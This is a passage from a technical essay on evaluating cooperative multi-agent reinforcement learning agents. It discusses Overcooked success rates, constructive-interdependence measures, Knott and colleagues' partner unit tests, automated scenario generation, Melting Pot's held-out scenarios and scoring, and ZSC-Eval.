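For agent B, the mean is five times 0.8 plus 0.2, or 4.2. The mean therefore gives the first soup the same weight as the ninth. Anyone who thinks the first matters more has a reason to look at the curve instead. If one agent's curve is never below another's, no choice of k can reverse their order. If the curves cross, as all three do here, the evaluator has to say which k matters and why, preferably before seeing the results.

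### Success rates with human partners

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates for agents that cooked with people. Its training method, Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), uses ordinary self-play but constantly changes the kitchen, drawing on a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. The idea is that an agent that can't memorise a route has to learn the task itself, which should also help it work with a partner who takes a different route.

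The study had 80 participants, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played several rounds of 200 steps, half the usual length, with a different agent each time and in random order. Although the CEC agents had never seen either layout, they had a significantly higher success rate than FCP agents that had trained on the layout (p < 0.001). They came close to E3T agents but did not outperform them. E3T trains an agent with a partly random partner and teaches it to predict the partner's moves.

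It is unclear what counted as success, because the paper does not give a number of soups or any other condition that a round had to meet. Its text gives the ranking without percentages. The caption of the main chart uses the term "success rates", but the text discussing the same results refers to score and reward. The project page by Jha and colleagues also uses the term without defining it. The rates could be the share of rounds with at least one delivery, or the mean score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that delivers one soup in every round would get 100% on the first measure and perhaps 20% on the second. The result is therefore good evidence about which agents did better overall with people, but not about how often a person ended up with a partner who was no use at all.

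The definition makes no difference in one part of the study. The FCP and E3T agents, each trained on a single kitchen, scored zero on all 100 newly generated layouts, so their success rate is 0% for any k.

The participants' ratings did not match the agents' success rates. On seven questions about how the agents behaved, people rated CEC agents above all those trained on a single layout, including E3T, which scored higher. CEC agents also bumped into people less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent may deliver fewer soups when it gives way and adapts to a person's inefficient plan. They also warn that an agent can score highly by doing the work itself and ignoring its human partner.

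### Soups that one cook makes alone

The main objection to counting deliveries is that a delivered soup does not prove that two cooks worked together, except in a layout like Forced Coordination. The person may have done everything while the agent stood out of the way, or the reverse.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tested how well the score reflects this. They set a delivery target of three soups within a time limit, but reported average returns rather than the share of teams that reached the target. They mainly studied how often one cook's action made the other's possible. They describe each action by what must be true beforehand and what it makes true. If one cook's action makes something true that the other cook's later action requires, the two actions form an interdependence. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other can then pick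 it up.

An interdependence is constructive if it meets two conditions. First, the object must end up in the finished product, as an onion does when it goes into a delivered soup. Second, the first cook must not get the object back in the same state, and the second cook must not have held it in that state before. Passing an onion back and forth ten times therefore does not count as constructive.

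The four kinds of agent tested, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, were all trained with varied populations of partners to maximise the return. The agents played in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to cooperate, and in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. Their partners were copies of themselves, models of human players, a scripted cook, and 36 students.

The self-play results in Counter Circuit give the clearest support for the objection. COLE and HSP both averaged 120 points, or six soups at the usual 20 points each. COLE's teams had 10.23 constructive interdependencies per episode and HSP's had 1.82. No threshold on deliveries could separate these two agents, although COLE passes ingredients often and HSP rarely does.

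The table below gives the results with people. Its last two columns show how often an agent ignored an object the person had put within its reach.

| Agent | Return, Forced Coordination | Constructive, Forced Coordination | Return, Counter Circuit | Constructive, Counter Circuit | Ignored, Forced Coordination | Ignored, Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 56.87 | 11.37 | 76.21 | 1.89 | 38% | 70% |
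| MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 50 | 0.92 | 40% | 82% |
| HSP | 60.55 | 12.05 | 41.11 | 1.38 | 41% | 81% |
| FCP | 35.34 | 7.06 | 22.55 | 0.97 | 37% | 98% |

The correlation between return and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that return is a reasonable proxy for cooperation only in layouts that require cooperation.

The first half of that conclusion is close to simple arithmetic. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving counter, so three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup. Dividing the table's figures gives 3.9 to 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for all four agents. In Counter Circuit, the same calculation gives 0.4 to 0.9, and most soups involved no useful handover.

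The figures for ignored objects may overstate how often agents refuse to cooperate, because the measure counts anything a cook puts down that the partner could have used, even if the cook just wanted their hands free. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agents depend on what the person passes them, they ignored almost 40% of these objects, so perhaps only the excess over 40% in Counter Circuit reflects a refusal to cooperate.

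A low count of interdependencies doesn't prove that one cook did all the work. Two cooks who work separately, each making their own soups, would also score close to zero, and that may be a sensible way to divide the task in a large kitchen. To find out who did the work, an evaluator would also have to count each cook's contributions.

The scripted cook gives a more direct test. In Counter Circuit, it only put onions on the middle counter, so the agent had to cook and serve. Over 50 runs, COLE averaged 36 points with 0.60 constructive interdependencies, and MEP averaged 43.33 points with 0.83. The 0.83 is from the table, but the text and the 2025 preprint by Biswas and colleagues both have 1.83. If both cooks had followed the passing strategy, the interdependency counts would have been 4.4 and 6.6. HSP and FCP scored no points.

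A delivery threshold works well here. The scripted cook never serves a soup, so the tested agent makes every delivery, and k = 1 is enough to fail HSP and FCP, which delivered none. Their failure is worse than a reluctance to cooperate, because both could have ignored their partner and fetched the onions themselves. The partner's presence, or the onions on the counter, stopped them from doing a job that one cook can do alone. COLE and MEP pass the same threshold, having mostly ignored their partner and still produced about two soups.

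A failure at a low k is therefore more informative than a success. When a team delivers nothing in a kitchen where one competent cook would be enough, something has gone badly wrong, whichever cook is at fault. A success is easy to interpret only if neither cook could have achieved it alone. The Forced Coordination layout guarantees this for any k. In other layouts, an evaluator could first measure how many soups each cook delivers beside a partner who stands still in a corner, and then set k above the higher number. A team that passes must have benefited from having two cooks, though perhaps only because two cooks can do more work than one.

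Training could change some of this. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive interdependence, with a weight of 0.3, to the reward of FCP, MEP and HSP. The agents passed objects increasingly often during training, but their task reward stayed about the same, so counting only soups would not have revealed the difference between the old agents and the new ones.

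## Unit tests for partner behaviour in Overcooked

An evaluator who counts soups will discover a weakness only if some partner happens to expose it. Knott and colleagues instead chose the troublesome behaviour themselves. They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where programmers check code with unit tests, small cases with a specified input and correct output. In Overcooked, the input is a kitchen in a particular state with a partner behaving in a particular way, and the correct output is what a sensible cook would do next.

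### Rare partners and small trials

Rare failures hardly change an average. Suppose one partner in a hundred behaves in a way that keeps an agent from delivering any soups, and the agent delivers five soups, worth 20 points each, with everyone else. Its expected return is 99 instead of 100, and a pool of 20 partners probably won't include one who causes the failure.

A small trial with people has the same weakness. With 40 participants, the chance of missing this kind of partner is 67% (0.99⁴⁰). If 10,000 people later use the agent, about 100 will run into the problem. Knott and colleagues tried human partners in early experiments, but people played so differently from one another that the results were hard to interpret without a huge sample. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar reason for not relying on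 user studies of robots. Observing rare failures would take very many participants, and the robot's unexpected movements could put them at risk.

### Three categories of test

Knott and colleagues divide their tests by what the agent has to cope with. In a state test, the right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is. In a partner test, it depends on the partner, but the agent doesn't need to remember anything. In a memory test, the agent can recognise the partner's behaviour only by watching for a while. The suite covers ten situations:

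| Category | Situation | To pass, the agent must |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on the counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on the counter |
| State | The agent is in an unlikely place | Carry on playing |
| State | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Carry on playing |
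| Partner | The partner blocks the supply of something the agent needs | Take one from a counter instead |
| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own on the counter |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move |
| Memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

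In one version of the blocked-path test, a stubborn partner is carrying a soup to deliver and won't give way, so the agent has to step aside. The stationary partner is harder to identify. At any single moment, a person who has left the keyboard looks the same as one who is about to move, so the agent has to notice that its partner hasn't moved for some time and deliver the waiting soup itself. A random partner is hard to identify for a similar reason, because any one of its moves might be part of a sensible plan.

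### From an imagined situation to a score

A test begins as a loose idea, such as "the partner has stopped playing" or "someone left plates on the counters". Knott and colleagues turn it into a score as follows:

1. They reduce the idea to one or two exact positions in which the right response would be obvious to a person with time to think. For example, the partner is already holding a dish, a pot needs an onion, and the agent is in the best place to fetch one.
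2. They write down what the agent has to do within a time limit. (They do not give the length of the limit.)
3. They make several versions with slightly different positions for the objects, the agent and the partner, because a trained agent may react to details that should not matter.
4. They run 50 episodes, or rollouts, and take the proportion of passes as the score.

They then watch trained agents play, join in and deliberately behave oddly. Whatever goes wrong suggests new tests.

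Fifty runs of a single test can reveal an obvious weakness, but they give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate and can't rule out rare failures. If the true success rate is 65%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. An agent that passes all 50 runs could still fail almost 6% of the time.

Knott and colleagues developed this procedure on the standard kitchens. To avoid tailoring the procedure to those kitchens, they then designed four new ones and wrote a test suite for them. Bottleneck has a corridor that only one cook can use at a time, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the quickest route runs through a narrow middle. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach, but the cooks have to find their way around them.

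### Checking the tests with a planner

A low score would mean little if no sensible agent could pass. To check that one could, Knott and colleagues ran the tests on a hand-designed planning program, which lists the jobs to be done, chooses one and plans a route. At its most capable settings, it scored 86% on the state tests, 95% on the partner tests and 75% on the memory tests. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

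The planner's scores show that the tests can be passed, but its 75% is odd because it has no memory, apart from a rule that makes it move at random when it gets stuck. Knott and colleagues had expected it to do badly on the memory tests, and they take its scores as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour. The result also suggests that an agent can pass many of the memory tests without working out what kind of partner it has. An agent that always does the most urgent job will deliver the waiting soup whether its partner has gone away or is only slow. The trained agents had memory but scored lower, so they seem to lack something more basic than the ability to identify a partner.

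The check is also less independent than it looks, because the same people designed the planner and the tests, presumably with the same idea of good play. Scores from human players would be better evidence. The closest substitutes are two models of human players that Knott and colleagues tested. One is a behaviour-cloning model, a network trained to copy recorded human games. The other is the same planner with its settings fitted to human games. The last column of this table gives each model's average score with a set of validation partners.

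| | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human games | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The fitted planner's validation score is only 8% higher, yet it passes the state tests almost four times as often. Its slowness may partly explain this. The fitted settings made it pause on about 60% of steps on average, to imitate people who can't press keys at every step. A slow but sensible planner delivers fewer soups, but it can still pass a test if the time limit is generous.

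The cloned model's low scores do not mean that people would fail these tests. After removing the weakest games, Knott and colleagues had only about 30 recorded games per kitchen, which they split between training and validation models. A network trained on so few games has few examples to copy when a test puts it in an unusual position.

### Test scores beside average reward

Knott and colleagues used the suite to compare several ways of training an agent. For each method, they also calculated the validation reward, which is the agent's mean return with 20 partners. Ten partners were cloned models built from human games that were not used for the training models, and ten were planners with settings chosen by hand. The results below are averages over the four new kitchens, with five training runs for each method.

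| Change in training | Test scores | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start episodes from varied states | Mostly higher | Level with cloned partners, lower with planners |
| Train with one planner instead of one cloned model | Higher on state tests, otherwise similar or lower | Almost the same |
| Train with 20 cloned models instead of one | Higher | Higher |
| Train with 20 planners instead of one | Mostly similar or lower | Mostly similar or lower |
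| Train with ten of each instead of 20 cloned models | About the same | Higher |

The varied states came from recorded games between two people. Like Gessler and colleagues' later state augmentation, they get an agent used to situations outside its own routine. Judged only by validation reward, the change would have looked useless or harmful.

The test scores may not be the better guide here. The tests begin in the middle of a game, as varied-start training does, so agents trained this way have an advantage in them that they may not have with real partners. Knott and colleagues mention that games between people may lead to different states from games between a person and an agent, in which case the extra practice would be on the wrong states. In Center Pots, varied starts lowered rather than raised the partner-test score of agents that had trained with a planner. Knott and colleagues also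 give two accounts of where the reward fell. They write in their extended abstract that it stayed level for agents that trained with one partner and fell for those that trained with 20, but in the full paper they attribute the fall to the type of partner.

The mixed population gives a clearer example of a misleading average. It raised the validation reward significantly, but Knott and colleagues suspect this was because the validation partners were the same half-and-half mixture. When they separated the results by kitchen, the whole advantage came from Bottleneck. The agent had therefore improved in only one kitchen, with partners much like those it had trained with. The average reward made this look like a general improvement, but the test scores did not.

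Training with 20 cloned models raised both measures, as expected if it simply made the agents better at the game. It is less clear why training with 20 planners did not have the same effect. Knott and colleagues suggest that the planners differed too much for an agent to learn to work with all of them. Results did improve slowly as the number of planners increased, up to the maximum of 500.

They conclude from these comparisons that test scores and reward are "relatively uncorrelated". They don't give a correlation coefficient, but the two measures often disagree in their chart of 20 agents in Counter Circuit, each trained with a different planner. This is good evidence that the tests measure something other than reward, but it doesn't establish that the tests are any better at predicting success with people. Establishing that would take the sort of large human trial that the tests were meant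 to avoid.

### Situations with several reasonable responses

Knott and colleagues discarded any situation for which they could not find a version with one clearly correct response. In the onion example, the right move is clear only because the partner already has a dish. If the partner's hands were empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either a dish or an onion, depending on what the partner likes to do. Knott and colleagues say that such cases were fairly rare and that the remaining tests were hard enough for current agents. They suggest that later tests could accept any of several reasonable responses.

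The suite leaves out situations with more than one good response. These are rare, but they matter for unseen partners because conventions arise only in such situations, as with keeping left or right in a corridor. A test can require a particular response only if the partner's behaviour rules out the alternatives, as the stubborn partner's does. The suite therefore mainly tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar states and unhelpful partners, and does little to test whether the agent's habits fit those of a competent partner it hasn't met.

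A unit test can miss whether an agent's plan fits with its partner's. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a population of agents by self-play in many kitchens, then looked at what the agents do in Counter Circuit when they stand just below the right-hand pot, facing left, with an onion in hand. Some prefer to go left, while others prefer to move up or use the pot. If a test accepted both responses, all these agents would pass, even if two of them would get in each other's way. A more useful test would pair the agent with a partner who prefers one plan, then with one who prefers the other, and require it to fit in with both.

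### Untested cases and hidden failures

Averaging test scores can hide the specific failures that the tests were supposed to reveal. Suppose an agent always passes four of the five state tests but never delivers a soup left on the counter. It scores 80%, the same as an agent that passes each test 80% of the time. Knott and colleagues average over the tests in a category, and their charts show results by category and kitchen but not by individual test. A developer would need to see the result of every test, since one consistent failure may be easy to fix and is worth knowing about even when the average is high.

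The suite also covers only situations its designers thought of. None of the ten has a partner who undoes the agent's work, for instance by carrying off a dish the agent has just put down for later. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. They watched and played with trained agents partly to find cases they had not imagined, and they published the tests so that others could add more. Their main defence of the suite is that the usual alternative, average reward, covers only the edge cases "which are randomly encountered", as their poster puts it.

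They also argue that the suite will stay useful while agents score poorly on it, and that people can write harder tests once high scores become common. That is reasonable for comparing agents on the same suite. The 65% ceiling is less informative as an absolute figure, because the designers added tests after seeing where trained agents went wrong. With fewer of these tests, the same agents might have scored higher.

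### Searching for tests automatically

A program can search for situations that no designer would imagine. The simplest approach is useless: if the program controls the partner and looks for the worst result, the partner can just block the serving area. According to *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020), searching for the single worst case in human-robot teamwork has a similar flaw. It finds cases that are easy to discover but unlikely to happen, such as a person steadily pushing a robot's joystick in the wrong direction.

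A quality-diversity search instead looks for many different failures. The program keeps a grid in which each cell represents one type of situation, such as a certain distance between objects and amount of noise in the person's movements. It repeatedly alters a stored scenario, runs the new version and finds its cell. The program stores the new version if the cell is empty or holds a less severe failure. The resulting collection covers both nearly perfect and erratic human behaviour.

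*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) generated Overcooked kitchens that are guaranteed to be playable. Teams behaved very differently across these kitchens, even though the robot always ran the same planning algorithm. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) explains the method. A network trained on kitchens designed by people proposes a layout, and a second program makes the smallest changes needed to make it playable. The search then sorts the kitchens by measures such as how long the two cooks get stuck. In one difficult kitchen, everything the team needs is beside one cook in a narrow corridor, where that cook blocks the other.

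Knott and colleagues had called for more varied kitchens to train robust agents. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent in varied kitchens with a varied population of partners. In Overcooked, it had a higher average return with 73 human participants than agents trained by five other methods, and people rated it the most adaptable. But the average return comes from short games of 200 steps and doesn't show whether the agent would take over from a partner who stops moving.

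Some searches vary the person's behaviour as well as the surroundings. Bhatt and colleagues studied a robot arm that stamps packages while a person labels them. The robot tries to guess which package the person will choose and go to a different one. In one scenario, two packages behind the robot led it to move towards the one in front just as the person was reaching for it. The researchers recreated four scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements, to check that the failures were not artefacts of the simulation. They did not measure how often people would move like that unprompted, and Nikolaidis lists the realism of simulated people as an open problem.

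A program that generates tests also needs a criterion for failure. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses a threshold on the return. An episode fails if its return would fall in roughly the lowest 5% of the same team's returns from random starting positions. The method searches for positions in which the agents' predictions of the future return disagree. In a task where one agent tells another where to go, it found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000.

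In a separate coin-collecting task, the starting positions chosen by all the search methods gave an average reward 10.0% to 28.7% higher than random positions did. The failure rate was also higher, at 13.2% to 25.0% compared with 8.6% for random positions, because both very good and very bad episodes became more common. The average alone would have made these positions seem easier. However, the teams in these experiments had trained together, and the method requires access to every agent's predictions. An evaluator could not use it with another developer's agent if only that agent's moves were visible.

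A generated test may also be impossible to pass. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by running m different policies on each candidate test x:

difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) / m, if at least one policy passes; otherwise 0

A test can enter the suite only if at least one policy passes it, so with five policies, the hardest test allowed is one that four of them fail. Betten and colleagues apply this rule to single agents. In Overcooked, it would exclude a test whose partner permanently blocks the serving area, because no policy could pass it. It would also exclude any test that is possible but too hard for every policy in the set.

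Neither of these methods requires anyone to define the right move. Nor does the method of Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, which compares an agent's result with what another policy achieves from the same position. They tested TiZero, a football program that had trained for 45 days, against 51 reference policies, most of them earlier versions of itself. Their search moved the players and the ball until a reference policy did better against TiZero than TiZero did against a copy of itself. The difference is a lower bound on TiZero's regret. In the positions they found, TiZero scored own goals and handled the offside rule poorly.

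An evaluator could use the same comparison with a cooperative partner, even though football teams compete. If the partner's hands are empty and the agent could fetch either a dish or an onion, the evaluator wouldn't have to decide in advance which is correct. The agent would fail only if a reference policy earned clearly more with the same partner, so the evaluator could keep the ambiguous situations that Knott and colleagues discarded.

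## Melting Pot's held-out scenarios

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, also puts agents in specified situations, but it doesn't prescribe a correct move. Its designers train a group of agents that the tested agents have never met, put the tested agents among them and measure how much reward the tested agents earn. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 environments and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 environments and more than 250 scenarios.

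Each scenario combines a substrate, which is the physical environment with its map, objects and rules, and a background population, which is a set of agents that fill some of the player slots. Developers may train in the substrate as much as they like, but their agents first meet the background population in the test. A drop in the score should therefore come from the unfamiliar agents rather than the substrate.

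### Focal and background players

The agents under test are the focal population. Each player in Melting Pot collects its own reward, whereas the cooks in Overcooked share one. With m focal players, the score for a scenario is their mean return:

focal per-capita return = (1/m) · Σ E[Rᵢ], over the focal players i

Here E[Rᵢ] is player i's own expected return. The background players' rewards do not count toward the score. If three focal players earn 6, 4 and 2 points while five background players earn 10 each, the score is 4.

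The evaluator draws each focal player independently from the trained population, so the same agent may fill two places while another is missing. A population that relies on one member to do a certain job will do worse when that member is missing.

Leibo and colleagues compare a developer to a car maker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. Their scenarios therefore vary the ratio of focal to background players. In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, which tests whether the focal group's way of working holds up when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and the focal players usually have to fit in with them. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each.

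In a further mode, universalisation, copies of a single agent fill every place, which exposes a hidden division of labour. In one environment, players carry molecules to keep two food-producing reactions going. Agents trained with the OPRE algorithm averaged 237.9 points with their training group, at least 138.6 in every scenario with strangers, and 1.5 when copies of one agent had to do everything.

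### Training the strangers

Leibo and colleagues made the background players, which they call bots, by choosing a behaviour and training bots with extra rewards for it. They then ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected any that had not learned the behaviour. For more complicated behaviour, they trained several simple skills and wrote a short program to switch between them. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, one such bot cleans only while others are cleaning.

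The designers could even make partners for testing a skill that current agents lacked. In one apple-picking game, two players must each guard one of a room's two entrances and avoid stripping its trees. Agents rarely learned to trust each other enough to do this. During training, the designers penalised their bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room, so each bot stayed in its own half and guarded its own door. An agent that can do its share can rely on such a bot, even though the bot hasn't learned to trust other players.

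### Turning returns into scores

Rewards differ greatly between environments, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them within each scenario:

score = (return − lowest return of any agent) / (highest return of any agent − lowest return of any agent)

An agent that acts at random usually gets the lowest return, and the highest usually goes to an exploiter, which is an agent trained on the test scenario itself for up to a billion steps.

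Using an exploiter's score as the top of the scale works badly when the exploiter fails to learn. Four of the Overcooked-based kitchens in Melting Pot 2.0 each have a scenario with a partner who never moves. The exploiters did no better there than a random agent, so the top of the scale means very little. Agapiou and colleagues warn that scores look "artificially high" in such cases. In another kitchen scenario, with a skilled partner, the random agent beat the trained agents because it stayed out of the way.

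### Pure Coordination, scenario by scenario

Pure Coordination in the Matrix has eight players who look identical. They collect items in three colours, and one player can then fire a beam at another to compare collections. If each has collected only one colour, both get 1 point for a match and nothing otherwise. Mixed collections earn a fraction: a player with three red items and one blue gets 0.75 with a partner who has only red, and so does the partner. All three colours are worth the same, so a group's choice of colour is purely a convention. (Interests are not perfectly shared, because the player hit by the beam then sits out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps.)

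Leibo and colleagues used each of several algorithms to train a group of eight agents. The table gives mean returns for three of them: A3C, a well-established method; V-MPO, a newer one; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents.

| Situation | Focal players | Background players | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 8 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | – | 0.1 |
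| One stranger with a fixed colour | 7 | 1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Four strangers with assorted colours | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Hosts who collect colour A | 1 | 7 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Hosts who collect colour B | 1 | 7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Hosts who collect colour C | 1 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Over the five scenarios with strangers, A3C averages 2.6 points, or 59% of what it earned with its training group. Most of the loss occurs when it is alone among seven hosts, where it keeps only 25% to 61% of its training score. It keeps 91% when one stranger joins and 82% when half the players are strangers. A3C fails mainly as a lone newcomer, when it does not adopt a convention that everyone else already follows.

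The three visits can also show whether the newcomer adapts to its hosts. The exploiters average about 3.4 points. A competent player who chose a colour blindly would match its hosts in about one of the three scenarios and average roughly a third of the exploiters' score, or 1.1. OPRE averages 1.0, V-MPO 1.4 and A3C 1.8. OPRE has the best training score but shows no sign of adapting to its hosts, while A3C seems to adapt a little. A single visit could not have shown this, because A3C's 2.7 with the first hosts might only mean that its own group had settled on colour A. But these figures come from one training run per algorithm, so they are better evidence about these three groups of agents than about the algorithms.

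The high scores in the other two scenarios are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because focal players also meet one another and can earn most of their points that way. When half the players are strangers, Leibo and colleagues recommend choosing mainly familiar partners. These two scenarios test whether strangers disrupt a group, while only the visits test whether an agent can work with strangers.

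### Averages over scenarios

For their overview, Leibo and colleagues average the scenario scores within each environment, so the result depends on how many scenarios of each kind the designers wrote. In Pure Coordination, V-MPO averages 2.3 points and OPRE 2.1 over five scenarios, three of which are visits. V-MPO scores higher on the visits (1.43 to 1.00), and OPRE scores higher on the other two (3.85 to 3.70). If the visits had less than about a quarter of the weight, OPRE would come first.

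An average can also hide a total failure. One of the 2021 kitchens has four cooks and a counter that nobody can cross, so no cook can make a soup alone. A3C agents could not cook at all there, and they scored zero with their own training group. In one scenario, three A3C agents hosted a trained cook and averaged 0.2 points. In the other, a lone A3C agent visited three trained cooks and averaged 211.7, but those points came from its hosts' work, and a random agent in the same place averaged 198.6. The mean of the two scenarios is 106, which wrongly suggests that A3C is a mediocre cook.

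Rescaling the returns does not help, because the lowest return is set to zero. V-MPO had the lowest return as a visitor, 125.0, apparently because it got in the way. The random agent therefore scores 0.51 on that visit, and A3C scores 0.60.

The same thing happens in two of the newer kitchens, where Villin and colleagues report a higher mean for OPRE than for V-MPO (102.3 versus 78.6) but a lower result in the worst scenario (14.6 versus 36.1).

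The ranking over the whole suite also changed. In 2021, V-MPO came first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because only V-MPO rescaled rewards during training in the first experiment. The scenarios and computing setup had changed too, so we can't tell from the averages which algorithm copes best with unseen partners.

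### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, describes a public contest that researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind organised for the NeurIPS 2023 machine-learning conference through the competition site AIcrowd. Entrants submitted agents for games in which the players' interests partly conflict, and the organisers tested how well these agents cooperated with new partners in situations the entrants had not foreseen.

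The contest used the mean focal return. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of the entries, the organisers rescaled returns using the range of Melting Pot 2.0's baseline agents. A score above 1 means an entry beat the best baseline, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst. The width of this range matters when scores from different games are averaged. An extra 2 points raises an entry's score by 1 in a game where the best and worst baselines are 2 points apart, but by only 0.01 where they are 200 points apart.

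The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* examines the organisers' ranking in two ways. It compares the focal and background players' returns for the top 12 teams in each game, and concludes that focal return alone is too narrow a measure of cooperative intelligence. It also recalculates overall performance with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. This reduces the influence of outliers, but it discards the lowest quarter, where total failures would be. It also can't replace testing with new partners, because it only combines the existing results differently.

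*Beyond the high score* describes the demands that each test makes on cooperative abilities and combines these with an entry's scores to estimate a profile of what the entry can do. Such a profile could distinguish an agent that cannot follow a convention from one that cannot deal with free riders, even if their overall scores were equal. The paper also compares how well the profiles and other methods predict performance.

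The contest led to another for language-model agents, *The Concordia Contest*, held at NeurIPS in 2024. Its agents interact in natural language, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) again measures how well they find opportunities for mutual gain with varied partners.

### How strange the strangers are

The tested agents never train with Melting Pot's background players, but the designers chose which kinds of player to include. Many are specialists that always pursue one colour or one strategy, and the quality check removed candidates that behaved less clearly. Real partners may be inconsistent or change their minds. The designers also trained many of the background players with A3C, one of the algorithms under test.

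Villin and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of bots can matter a lot. They trained an agent for two of the kitchens with partners they had made themselves. It averaged 273.8 points in the official scenarios, but 195.7 with separate test partners they had made the same way as the training partners. The official bots were evidently easier to work with, at least for this agent.

A high score may not reflect cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues say that a clear majority of their scenarios have mixed incentives, and some of the games are purely competitive. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single focal player visits seven bots that always cooperate. Leibo and colleagues state that a rational visitor should exploit them. By the official measure, A3C averaged 30.9 points there, while a more cooperative version of A3C, trained to maximise the whole group's reward, averaged 5.7.

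An evaluator interested in cooperation can restrict the test to games of shared interest, or also measure the background players' rewards. Leibo and colleagues propose the second as a supplementary measure. They found that background players received more reward on average when playing with agents trained for the group's reward, although those agents generally scored lower themselves.

Because the scenarios are public, a developer can run many versions of an agent through them and keep the best one, even though the rules forbid training on them. Readers can't tell from the score whether this happened. Even the baselines had some indirect contact with the tests, because Agapiou and colleagues chose training settings partly by how well exploiters did, and exploiters train on test scenarios. The team did not use the generalisation scores to choose the settings, so the effect may well be small.

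### Melting Pot in later research

A paper can use Melting Pot without testing its agents with unseen partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates communicating agents in four of the games but omits the test scenarios, so its results cover only teams that trained together.

Other papers use part of the suite. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) places learning agents among teammates with fixed, pre-trained policies in six environments, including Pure Coordination and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses four of the 37 environments that are not zero-sum: the three where earlier algorithms' scores had varied least and the one where they had varied most. The averages in these papers are not comparable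 with one another or with those for the full suite.

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) do use official bots in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. Their method, PIP, trains an agent to estimate where an out-of-sight partner is and what it will do next. They tested it in a two-player mining game with three bots it had not trained with. PIP averaged 213.5 points, compared with 171.3 for GAMMA and 153.1 for GOAT, two earlier methods. This is good evidence that PIP does better on average with these bots, but the main results give only one figure per method, so PIP could still have failed with one of the three.

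## ZSC-Eval's generated partners and normalised scores

Melting Pot's designers chose each background player's behaviour and trained for it separately. *Quantifying Zero-shot Coordination Capability with Behavior Preferring Partners* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2023) instead generates many partners from a single formula and keeps a varied subset. For each partner, it compares the agent's return with the best return any policy could get. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later published the method as a toolkit, *ZSC-Eval* (2024), for Overcooked and a short football exercise.

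Part of their motive was that new self-play agents may behave much like existing ones. They trained several populations with MEP, a method that rewards varied behaviour, and changed the seed, training settings and network design each time. The populations still behaved much alike, so an agent trained with one of them would hardly be facing unseen partners in the others.

### Partners with preferences

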